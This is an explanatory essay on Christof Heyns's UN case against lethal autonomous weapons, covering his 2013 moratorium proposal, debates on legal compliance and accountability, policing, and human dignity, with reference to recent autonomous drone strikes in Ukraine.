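# Christof Heyns and the UN case against lethal autonomous robotics

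## Heyns, his UN mandate and the 2013 call for moratoria

Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without any further human decision. Christof Heyns (1959–2021), a South African professor of human rights law, made the first full-length case against them inside the United Nations. In April 2013, as the UN's independent expert on unlawful killing, he proposed that every state suspend the production and use of such weapons until governments had agreed on rules for them. The proposal led to the first debate on the subject in a UN body, and diplomats are still arguing about it.

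Heyns built his career at the University of Pretoria. He helped found its Centre for Human Rights during the states of emergency of the late apartheid years, and he directed it from 1999 to 2006. He was then dean of law until 2010 and later co-directed a new institute for international and comparative law in Africa (Bradlow and Viljoen, *Christof Heyns (1959–2021)*, 2021).

Heyns was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 2010 to 2016. From 2017 to 2020 he sat on the Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Weapons were only part of his UN work. Much of it dealt with how police treat protesters, and he had written his doctorate on civil disobedience. His Pretoria colleague Thomas Probert writes in an obituary for the University of Pretoria that Heyns thought the trouble with unlawful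 killings often lay more in unclear facts than in disputed norms. Autonomous weapons were an unusual subject for him because in 2013 there were no killings to investigate and the dispute was almost entirely about norms.

### A mandate on unlawful killing

A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid expert whom the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, appoints to report on one subject. Heyns (2013) began *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* with an account of his year. He had written to governments about alleged violations, visited Turkey, and issued public statements on executions in Iran, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, among other places. He was still waiting for Sri Lanka, Madagascar and Pakistan to accept his requests to visit. He could put a subject before the Council, with a text for states to respond to, but he could not enter a country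 uninvited or force a government to answer him, and his recommendations were not binding.

The mandate's work on weapons began with drones. In November 2002 a missile, allegedly from an American drone, killed six men in a car in Yemen, and Asma Jahangir, then Special Rapporteur, asked the US government to explain how this was consistent with international law. Her successor, Philip Alston, continued the correspondence. The chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* traces this history and collects Alston's and Heyns's writings on the subject. International law forbids the arbitrary deprivation of life (a killing that breaches international law) in both peace and war, so a weapon that changes how states decide whom to kill falls within the rapporteur's mandate. By 2016 Heyns was also arguing that other UN bodies deal with weapons of war but do not play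 the same role in domestic policing, so there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Council did not get involved.

Alston was also the first rapporteur to raise autonomous weapons. In a 2010 report to the General Assembly, he called for "urgent consideration" of the legal, ethical and moral implications of robotic technologies, and he wanted the UN to convene an expert group. His tone was more hopeful than Heyns's would be, and he also asked states to consider how to design the technology to improve compliance with the law.

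On 19 November 2012 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which Heyns cites as the leading statement of the case for a blanket ban on development, production and use. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012), the first American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its stated aim, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time, was to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. In April 2013, the month of Heyns's report, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a ban.

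### What counted as a LAR

Heyns defined lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs, as robotic weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is nearly word for word the Pentagon's definition, and he noted that Human Rights Watch endorsed it too, so in 2013 the two sides shared a definition of what they were debating. That agreement has since weakened. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of any settled meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in American policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the definition to include the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, regardless of which drone or missile delivers the force.

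Heyns classified weapons by the human's role in the decision process, which engineers call the loop. An armed drone has a human "in the loop", an operator who chooses the target and releases the missile. A supervised system has a human "on the loop", who watches and can override it. With a LAR the human is "out of the loop", though people remain in what Heyns called the "wider loop" because they program the goals and decide when to switch the weapon on and off.

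Heyns distrusted the case in which a human supervises the weapon and can veto its attacks. A robot's decision process may run in nanoseconds, and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind it. If the system marks a vehicle for attack, for example, she needs to understand why and act before it fires in order to veto the attack sensibly. If she can do neither, Heyns held, humans are "de facto out of the loop" and the weapon is effectively a LAR. It follows that a state cannot escape the category merely by assigning someone to supervise the weapon.

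He also distinguished "autonomous" from "automatic". An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting, while an autonomous one can operate in an open and changing environment. The behaviour of an autonomous machine may therefore be impossible to predict, especially in the chaos of battle and when it meets other autonomous systems. "Autonomous" does not imply anything like free will or moral agency.

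Heyns wrote that no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, though much of the development was secret. He listed six systems with partial autonomy, including the American Phalanx gun, which automatically detects, tracks and engages threats such as anti-ship missiles. Samsung Techwin's guard robots on the border between the two Koreas detected people through infrared sensors and had human operators, but also had an "automatic mode". Israel's Harpy finds and destroys radar emitters on its own.

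The Harpy meets Heyns's definition of a LAR because, once launched, it selects and engages a target without further human intervention. Yet he lists it among systems that fall short of one. Nothing in the definition excludes it, though one could argue that a radar signal is a narrow kind of target, or that Heyns was really worried about machines choosing people. Taken literally, the moratorium he went on to propose would therefore have covered some weapons already in service, which gave the states that owned them a reason to dispute definitions first.

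### What he asked for

In paragraph 113, the central recommendation, Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to urge every state to adopt its own moratorium on LARs. Each moratorium was to cover at least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use, and to last until states had agreed on an international framework for the future of these weapons. Because each state would impose its own moratorium, the pause could start before any treaty was negotiated.

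Heyns seems to have left research and development off the list deliberately. Earlier in the report he included them among the activities that arms control agreements typically restrict, but he called the importance of free scientific study "a powerful disincentive" to regulating them in this field. The moratoria he proposed would have let engineers design such weapons but not test them, though the words "at least" left states free to go further.

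The UN's press release did not preserve this distinction. When Heyns presented the report on 30 May 2013, the release described him as calling for a global pause in "the development and deployment" of these robots, but that phrase is not part of its direct quotations from him. Wittes (2013) reprinted the text in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*. The release's list also omits testing, as does UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. The public version was therefore broader than paragraph 113 on development and narrower on testing, so the report is the better source for what Heyns proposed.

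His other main request was that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights convene a High Level Panel of experts in fields from robotics and law to military operations and philosophy. The panel was to take stock of the technology, assess whether existing law was adequate, propose an international framework and publish a report within a year. It seems never to have met. When Heyns reported back to the Council in April 2014, after the year had passed, he called its debates "fruitful and productive" and pointed to a forthcoming panel discussion of experts, a much smaller exercise than the one he had requested.

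Heyns's remaining recommendations were modest. He said that developers should write codes of conduct and that states should be open about how they review new weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct these reviews, determining before they adopt a weapon whether international law would prohibit its use.

### Why act before the weapons existed

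In 2013, governments able to build LARs were saying that they had no present plans to use them. Heyns put little trust in these statements. He wrote that states had at first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, and had ruled out offensive use because they foresaw bad consequences. They dropped those intentions, he argued, once the technology promised an advantage over an enemy. His evidence on aeroplanes is thin, since his reference is a web page about First World War fighters. His claim about drones has better support, because Alston had described in 2010 how machines developed for reconnaissance had become a means of targeted killing.

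Heyns drew the more general argument from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people know too little about a technology's risks to regulate it well before it is developed, and that by the time they know enough, it is available and powerful interests depend on it. Heyns added that forecasts can bring about what they predict, because governments that expect LARs to matter will invest in them and so make them matter. He also feared "technology creep", in which small steps, none of them alarming, add up to a situation nobody chose.

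A moratorium is a reasonable answer to that dilemma because it keeps the choice open without requiring anyone to know yet what the permanent rule should be. But early regulation is difficult because people know too little about a technology's benefits as well as its dangers, and a moratorium has the drawback that states that stop testing will learn less about both.

Heyns dealt with the uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on those who wish to deploy LARs. They must show that "specific uses should in particular circumstances be permitted", and he wanted "considerable proof". In an Article 36 review, a state satisfies itself, privately and in good faith, that its new weapon is lawful, and then proceeds. Heyns's rule would instead bar each use of the weapon until its advocates had made the case for it. He did not say who would judge the proof, though presumably the international framework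 would have settled that.

### From drones to autonomy

In September 2013 Heyns delivered a report to the General Assembly on armed drones, which he treated quite differently from lethal autonomous robotics. He wrote that drones were "here to stay", and there was broad agreement that they were not illegal in themselves. Alston had explained why three years earlier, when he argued that a missile fired from a drone is no different in law from one fired from a helicopter, and that legality depends on whether the particular use complies with the rules.

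Heyns worried about the effect of drones on the governments that own them. A state that risks none of its own people faces less resistance at home when it uses force, and it can more easily keep the details from the public. He foresaw years of low-level violence with few limits on where or when it took place. He also thought states would be tempted to loosen the law to accommodate drones. One example was the attempt to justify strikes on the "associates" of an armed group by borrowing the idea of co-belligerency, which belongs to wars between states. Another was the "signature strike", in which the attacker targets people because of where they are or how they look. Such a strike is unlawful if the attacker lacks enough information to establish that those people are lawful targets.

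His remedy, excerpted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, was to insist that a strike satisfy every applicable body of law at once: the rules on using force in another state's territory, international human rights law, and, where there is an armed conflict, international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties fight. Human rights law is the default, and a state that wants the more permissive rules of war has to show that the conditions for them hold. As in the LARs report, Heyns put the burden on whoever wants to use more force. He also treated the precision of drones as a reason to demand more of their operators. If a drone can watch a target for longer than other aircraft can, its operators have a greater duty to check.

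Heyns wanted existing law applied more strictly to drones, but he called for a halt to LARs. The difference lies in who decides. A drone pilot may be thousands of miles from the target but still makes a decision about it. The munition doesn't distinguish the two, since either aircraft could carry the same missile. Aronson, in *Science, technology, and human rights*, quotes Heyns's 2016 formulation that greater autonomy points to an era in which humans can be "not only physically absent from the battlefield but also psychologically absent". In the 2013 report, he described this as a blurring of weapons and warriors, because the weapon would now make decisions about its own use.

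Heyns himself accepted that humans remain in the "wider loop". A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has made a decision, perhaps after much thought. But no one who could still hold back makes a decision about the particular person being targeted at that moment. Heyns thought this loss mattered for two reasons, the accountability gap and human dignity, and the comparison with drones provides neither.

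### Anderson and Waxman's objection

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, had argued against a ban in a 2012 essay, "Law and ethics for robot soldiers", and they published a critique of Heyns's report when it appeared. They argued that a ban would not work because autonomy arrives in small increments and military technology is continuous with civilian technology, which leaves no clear line at which to prohibit anything. A ban would also forgo humanitarian gains, in their view, because autonomous weapons used within proper bounds could spare lives on all sides, and rejecting them outright might itself be a failure to protect life. They pointed out, too, that if LARs are objectionable because they let one side fight at little risk, so are smart bombs and high-altitude airstrikes.

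Heyns addressed the consistency point directly, but this is the weakest of his replies. He wrote that reducing the risk to one's own forces is different from removing it altogether, at which point "war" becomes one-sided killing. That may be true, but a drone pilot on another continent runs no risk either, and Heyns did not think drones unlawful. LARs therefore differ from drones in the absence of a human decision, but not in the absence of risk.

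Heyns's argument about humanitarian gains was stronger. He argued that LARs might reduce deaths in each conflict but increase the total if they led states to fight more often. He also called the comparison between unmanned weapons and "boots on the ground" a false dichotomy, because the real alternative may be no force where the public would not support an invasion. These are claims about how governments would behave, and in 2013 neither side had data. But they show that Anderson and Waxman could not conclude that a more accurate weapon would mean fewer deaths without assuming how often states would use it.

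Heyns could also say that he had not proposed a ban. He accepted that LARs might comply with the law in some circumstances, such as when a system only returns fire on a traditional battlefield, and the eventual framework could have allowed such uses. On that reading, the moratorium would only delay the gains from LARs. But it had no end date. It was to last until states agreed on a framework, so if they never agreed, it would in effect be a ban.

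Heyns conceded that bright lines are hard to find in this area, and he reported the view of some experts that rules should address intent or use instead of the technology. Paragraph 113 partly follows that advice, since it lists things that states do and does not cover research. But Heyns lacked a way to check compliance. The Samsung guard robot is the same machine whether a soldier operates it or it runs in automatic mode, so an inspector could not tell from outside which mode its owner meant to use in a war. Heyns proposed more openness about weapons reviews but admitted that nobody can oblige states to disclose the results.

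The remaining option was for states to restrain themselves, and Heyns had one major example, US Directive 3000.09. He read it as "a form of moratorium" because it barred the development and fielding of LARs unless officials followed certain approval procedures, and he hoped that other states could build on it. This reading was generous, because a rule that permits a weapon after senior review is closer to a licensing system than to a suspension.

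The government can also rewrite this rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found no radical change in it, and objected that officials could still waive some of the senior reviews. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have come out by early December. By then the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to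 reach initial operational capability by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

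## Whether autonomous weapons can obey the law, and who answers when they fail

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, sorted the objections to these weapons under two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether a machine can choose targets at least as lawfully as a human in the same position. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether a machine ought to have that power even if it can. Many people in the debate consider only the first question. Heyns considered both, and answered the first at length. In war, whether a killing is arbitrary depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), so an attacker whose weapon breaks the rules of targeting also violates the right to life.

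### What the rules of targeting demand

Three rules matter most here, and every attack must satisfy all of them. Distinction allows an attacker to target combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. It protects everyone else, including wounded or surrendering soldiers. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to limit that harm.

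Distinction depends partly on good sensors but mostly on understanding what people are doing. In his 2013 report, Heyns imagined a LAR that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. A better camera would not settle this, because the metal may look like a rifle, the combatant may carry nothing visible, and he is a target only because of his part in the fighting. The 2017 article adds a hunter and a police officer, who carry guns but are not lawful targets. Uniformed armies make the task easier, but Heyns pointed out that most present-day conflicts are insurgencies or other irregular wars, often in cities, where conduct may be the only clue to who is fighting.

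Heyns thought proportionality would be even harder for a machine. The attacker has to weigh civilian lives against the value of the target, which changes over the course of the campaign. A bridge, for example, is worth much more while the enemy is retreating across it than it is the next day. Military lawyers explain the test using ideas such as common sense, good faith and the "reasonable military commander", and Heyns doubted that anyone could turn these into a program. He also reported one way around the problem, in which the commander judges proportionality and leaves narrower tasks to the weapon. The law allows this because proportionality applies to an attack as a whole, not to each engagement within it.

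Autonomous weapons look strongest on the rule of precaution. A drone can loiter above a target while its computer calculates the angle of attack least likely to hurt bystanders. Yet precaution also requires calling off an attack when something unexpected happens, and the person who activated the weapon may have done so long before. The longer the time between activation and attack, the more the outcome depends on software handling events its designers did not foresee.

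### What Heyns conceded

Heyns called human compliance with IHL "appallingly low". He accepted that robots do not rape or kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they would torture only if programmed to. He also took from earlier writers the idea of a robot that can "shoot second". A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may fire at once out of fear. A ground robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first, which makes it easier to follow the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. Over many such encounters, he wrote, this could save great numbers of lives.

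The example supports autonomy less than it seems to. The robot can risk waiting because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it, which is also true of a robot that a soldier steers by remote control. Autonomy has an advantage over remote control only where the radio link is too slow or the enemy is jamming it.

Heyns thought perfection was too much to ask of autonomous weapons, because humans make mistakes in "a disconcerting number of cases". He suggested a kind of Turing test in which experts compare the results of human and machine targeting and try to tell which is which. If the machine consistently did as well or better, its targeting would count as proper. But he also wanted autonomous weapons to withstand closer scrutiny than the average soldier. Other soldiers usually judge a soldier's mistakes, and they sympathise. Heyns did not want to extend that leniency to machines.

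Heyns even allowed that using such weapons might become a duty. The 2013 report mentions the argument that a state would have to use LARs if they complied with IHL better than the human alternatives, much as some human rights groups say that an army with smart bombs should use them instead of less precise ones. By 2017 he was writing that commanders may have a duty to use any technology that helps them target better, and that machines would comply with the law in more cases as they improved. He therefore could not base a permanent ban on the rules of targeting alone.

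### Arkin's governor and Schmitt's desert

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed building legal compliance into the robot. His "ethical governor" is a software check between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It tests each proposed attack against constraints that programmers drew from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that violates one. This should work well for fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on firing near a hospital whose location is on the map. However, the governor relies on the robot's description of the scene, so if the robot mistakes a piece of metal for a rifle, the governor allows the attack. It would stop a robot from attacking someone it had correctly identified as a civilian, but knowingly attacking civilians is more typical of human crimes than of machine errors.

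Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied to Human Rights Watch in 2013 that the existing law is adequate. He distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians may be lawful against tanks in a remote desert, but a commander who releases it in a town breaks the law. According to Spagnolo's *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* (2017), Schmitt also rejects the assumption that humans fight more lawfully than machines.

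Heyns agreed that an autonomous weapon is most likely to comply with the law in a place without civilians, such as a desert. But he attributed that compliance to people, not the machine. Whoever chose the desert had already separated fighters from civilians, and a programmer who loads one man's face into a recognition system has done the same. So he and Schmitt would permit many of the same uses, but they disagree about what makes those uses lawful. If Heyns is right, a good record in the desert is almost no evidence of how the weapon would behave in a town.

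### Weapons that now choose their own targets

Heyns's 2013 statement that no state had deployed a fully autonomous lethal robot is out of date. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian account *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, writes that the drones lost contact with their operator once they entered the chosen area, then searched for targets and attacked them unaided. He adds that the technique has not been widely used. The source for the test is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." On that description, any distinction between soldiers and civilians came from the person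 who chose the field.

There is physical evidence for a second case. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). They found no antenna or other link to an operator, only a cheap Nvidia minicomputer and software trained to recognise propane tanks. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, reports the New York Times's judgement that this appears to be the war's first documented case of a fully autonomous weapon choosing its own target. Although the investigators work for one side in the war, the absence of an antenna is stronger evidence than a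 manufacturer's recollection.

Those two incidents account for at least five deaths. Drones that take over only after a pilot has picked the target are far more common. In tests by Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster, drones from seven manufacturers had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six passed, and Brave1 said that successful hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). The operator still decides when to switch on the autonomous mode. Because a human also selects the target, these drones fall outside Heyns's definition, and the tenfold rise does not measure the spread of weapons that select their own targets.

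Software that only recommends targets is a different case, because a person has to approve each strike. But in April 2016 Heyns warned a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss these weapons, that people were growing used to deferring to machines that process information faster than they can. *Out from the shadows* (Acheson, 2016) reports that he added that they might defer even when they had time to override the machine. The approving officer is still the person to hold responsible, but her approval may not involve much judgement.

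### Who answers for a wrongful strike

In the Zaporizhzhia case, part of the answer is clear. Somebody sent the drone to a petrol station, and if the station was a civilian object, whoever ordered the attack broke the rule of distinction before the software had done anything. The gap that worried Heyns appears in a different case. Suppose a commander had launched the same drone at a military fuel depot, with good reason to believe that no civilians were near, and the software had steered it to the propane tanks of a petrol station down the road. Three civilians would then have died in a place that no human had chosen.

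The drone cannot answer for it, and Heyns called jailing or fining a robot "an obvious exercise in futility".

The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, because the law already holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. Heyns saw the analogy with a robot subordinate but doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal liability. The doctrine also presupposes that the subordinate committed a crime, which a robot cannot do. The commander would be guilty if he knew that the robot tended to stray, but not if it had performed well in every test.

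Heyns also listed the subordinates who deploy the weapon among those who might be held responsible, but did not discuss them separately. His later work ties responsibility to control. The drone had no antenna, so the operator's control ended at launch. She could answer for launching it in the wrong place or ignoring a fault, but hardly for its later change of course.

The programmers might also be held responsible, since their software confused a petrol station with a depot. Spagnolo notes that critics of criminal liability for programmers and commanders object that it does not fit the guilty state of mind that war crimes require. An honest coding error does not involve that state of mind. Heyns himself objected that a great many people build such a system and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact.

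That leaves civil damages against the manufacturer, perhaps without proof of fault, as in product liability law. Heyns replied that this law was largely untested on robots, and that it was unfair to expect victims, who often lack money, to sue in a foreign country. The Zaporizhzhia wreck shows how complicated such a suit could become. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer in Russia, but that buyers can get it through resale markets. A court would be unlikely to hold the maker of a general-purpose computer liable because a stranger built it into a bomb.

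The state is the strongest candidate to hold responsible, since it answers for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty. Heyns favoured more emphasis on state responsibility, but he made an exception for armed groups, which are not states. State responsibility also punishes no individual, and he cited the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that "men, not … abstract entities" commit international crimes. Compensation can be hard to collect from a state too. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, so the families in Zaporizhzhia cannot take it to the court in Strasbourg.

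### Why a missing culprit would violate the right to life

Heyns understood the right to life as both forbidding arbitrary killing and requiring the state to investigate suspicious deaths and hold those responsible to account. In his April 2014 report to the Human Rights Council, he explained that a failure to investigate properly is itself a violation, and that courts have found violations on this ground even when they could not attribute the killing to the state. It would follow that when a state's weapon leaves nobody to hold responsible for a killing, the state violates the right a second time. Heyns had gone further in 2013, writing that if the nature of a weapon makes responsibility impossible, its use should count as unlawful.

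This argument has a weak step because, as Spagnolo points out, the duty to investigate is an obligation of means and not of result. A state that investigates promptly, independently and thoroughly, and finds that nobody was at fault, has arguably met this duty. Heyns held that accountability must be possible in principle even if it often fails in practice, so he could reply that an inquiry that could never find anyone responsible would be a formality. But after most strikes with autonomous weapons, investigators could find someone responsible, since they can always ask whether someone released the weapon recklessly, and sometimes they will find that someone did.

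A case that Heyns cited for another purpose also supports his critics. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot members of the IRA because they honestly but mistakenly believed the IRA members were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights held that the soldiers' use of force did not violate the right to life, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. A court can therefore hold a state to account for a badly planned killing even when the people who fired made an honest mistake.

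### Closing the gap

Heyns suggested several remedies in 2013. A state could name the responsible person before it used the weapon, an idea he took from Arkin. It could also fit the weapon with recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use, whoever the victim was. Lawmakers could divide responsibility among those who might bear it, amend the rules on command responsibility, or place more of the responsibility on the state.

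Naming someone in advance guarantees a defendant, but that person may have been unable to prevent the death. Splitting responsibility risks leaving no defendant, and Heyns later warned that "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is". Recording what the weapon does looks more promising. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators in Zaporizhzhia found the object-recognition code unencrypted and readable, so they could establish what the drone was looking for. They were lucky, because a drone that explodes on arrival may destroy its recorder, and one without an antenna cannot transmit footage. Even a complete record might not explain the decision. Spagnolo cites an expert who told a British parliamentary inquiry that algorithms can be too complex to describe in clear English, and doubts that relatives would accept an answer they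 could not understand.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, made the most developed proposal in her 2016 article "War Torts", which Heyns lists in a footnote but does not discuss. She accepts that an autonomous weapon may do something that looks like a war crime without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that no one would then be guilty under criminal law. She would leave criminal law unchanged and add a counterpart to accident law that makes states liable for serious violations of IHL by their weapons. In the altered Zaporizhzhia case, Russia would owe compensation and no one would go to prison.

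Schmitt argues that the accountability gap is much smaller than it looks, because people still program the weapon and decide to use it, and they are liable if they do either criminally. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes the opposite from the recent killings and wants new rules that reach beyond individual human intent.

Most of the accountability gap seems to be a defect in current law that states could fix. They could in principle accept strict liability for their own weapons, though they may not want to. Nobody would be guilty if everyone had acted carefully, but that is also true when an ordinary missile malfunctions, and nobody thinks missiles are unlawful for that reason. Heyns could fairly answer that a malfunction is an exception, while some unpredictability is part of how an autonomous weapon works. States could deal with this by making it a crime to release a weapon whose behaviour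 the user cannot adequately predict. The accountability argument therefore supports strict conditions on use better than it supports a permanent ban.

### Why policing is the harder case for machines

IHL is often not the main law that applies to autonomous weapons, according to the Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, and it does not cover ordinary policing. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, which grew out of a talk to CCW delegates in May 2014, Heyns (2016) found stronger reasons for concern about fully autonomous weapons in policing than in war. Police officers have a duty to protect the public, and the law requires them to be more closely involved than soldiers in each decision to use force. He concluded that such weapons "should have no role to play in law enforcement".

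Heyns set out the standards for using force in his April 2014 report. A soldier may attack an enemy combatant because of his status, even if he threatens nobody at that moment. A police officer may use force only as a last resort and only against an imminent threat, which Heyns described as "a matter of seconds, not hours". She must start with the least force that will work, and may kill intentionally only to save a life. She must let a thief escape if he endangers nobody and she can stop him only by shooting him.

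An officer who activates an autonomous weapon in the morning cannot know who will pose an imminent threat in the afternoon, so the machine would have to judge that. In another 2014 report, to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns questioned whether it could, given how poorly such systems interpreted human intentions. He added that unmanned systems generally cannot make arrests, the alternative that the law prefers. Less lethal weapons do not solve the problem, because the duty to use minimum force applies to tear gas as well. When he presented his concerns that October, he said that even a remote-controlled armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people in need (quoted in ICLA's *A drone is not a cop* (2014)).

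Police may kill to defend themselves or other people, but a robot has no life to defend, so being shot at does not by itself justify a robot in killing. It could lawfully kill only to protect someone else, such as a hostage, and a mistake might kill the person it was meant to save. The best argument for allowing such a robot is its speed, since it might occasionally save a hostage by reacting faster than any officer could.

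Spagnolo reaches a conclusion close to Heyns's, but adds that a police robot would need detailed information about the people around it to judge a threat well, which means surveillance and profiling. The better the robot became at protecting the right to life, the more it would threaten privacy and equal treatment. He also argues that states must keep checking that fully autonomous machines work correctly, and that an officer supervising a less autonomous one must halt it if she sees that it is about to endanger someone's life.

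Spagnolo's examples from real policing were less advanced than the weapons discussed in theory. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot, which officers controlled remotely. That same year, in a passage Acheson quotes, Heyns and the UN rapporteur on freedom of assembly recommended that officers remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". The Dallas robot meets that condition, whatever one thinks of the decision to kill. A German system that Heyns described in 2014 does not, because it automatically releases tear gas at people who ignore a warning and enter a restricted area.

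## The argument that machines should not decide to kill

Heyns thought it might be wrong for an autonomous weapon to kill even an enemy soldier who was a lawful target, because no human had decided on the killing. This objection would apply even if the weapon never made a mistake, so that no civilian died and nobody had to answer for a wrongful strike. The rules of targeting mainly protect civilians, but this argument, if it succeeds, also protects enemy soldiers.

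In paragraphs 89 to 97 of the 2013 report, Heyns started from an assumption he found in most legal and moral codes, that a human should make any decision to end a life. He pointed out that people let machines act as line umpires but not as judges, and that courts avoid trying defendants in their absence. He also cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires combatants to have a person in command, and the Martens Clause, which applies "the principle of humanity" to armed conflict. Each rule gives his argument only limited support, since a robot can belong to a unit with a human commander, and people disagree about what the principle of humanity requires.

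In those paragraphs, Heyns wrote that some human being has to "internalize" the cost of each life lost, and that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality". He did not use the word "dignity". He added that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify using them. In 2013 he left open whether it is wrong and asked for a pause. In his 2017 article on the right to a dignified life, he concluded that it is wrong for machines to make that decision.

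### Asaro's claim that killing by machine is arbitrary

Both texts draw on an argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that IHL implicitly requires a human to deliberate before anyone uses lethal force. Heyns then argued that humans have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate such an authority to a machine. Every death that results from a machine's decision would then be arbitrary and unlawful, even if the person killed was a lawful target.

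Asaro's argument depends on the unstated requirement for human judgement. Sharkey (2019) explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that he infers this requirement from the kind of rules IHL contains. Under Red Cross guidelines, for example, a civilian has joined the fighting if his act did enough harm, caused that harm directly and was meant to help one side. Unlike the rules of chess, such tests need interpretation. But this argument is about what machines cannot do, and it would lose its force if a machine could interpret the tests as well as a lawyer. Asaro also proposed updating IHL to prohibit these weapons and to establish that killing requires human judgement, which suggests that the law does not already clearly require it.

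Heyns wanted somebody to "sign off" on the conclusion that force was necessary in the particular case, at some point in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack but not before every shot. One could object that a computer would kill less arbitrarily than a person, because it treats like cases alike. Heyns replied that war seldom presents the same case twice, and that consistency is not good in itself, since genocide is also consistent.

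### What the target loses

Heyns's legal claim rests on a concern for human dignity. That concern draws partly on an idea associated with Immanuel Kant, that nobody may treat a human being as a mere object. An algorithm reduces people to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code", Heyns wrote, and one death becomes indistinguishable from another. This argument assumes that whoever decides to kill a person must at least be capable of seeing him as a person. The condition is weak, since even a soldier who feels only contempt for the enemy has that capacity, but no machine has it.

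He also objected that the decision to kill comes too early, before anyone knows the circumstances. Whoever writes the targeting software or activates the weapon decides that people who fit a certain description will die. Heyns compared this to a mandatory death penalty, in which a legislature requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think such laws violate the right to life, because a judge should consider whether another punishment would do.

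The comparison holds only if a state owes each person it kills an individual decision. It owes a prisoner that decision, but not an enemy soldier, because international humanitarian law lets a commander attack soldiers for their status alone. The comparison therefore works best against a weapon that waits for days before it fires, since the facts its user relied on may have changed.

His third concern was mercy. In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns used the story to illustrate his claim that force in war must pass two barriers. It must be lawful, and a human being must then think it necessary and warranted in the particular case, which is the barrier an autonomous weapon removes.

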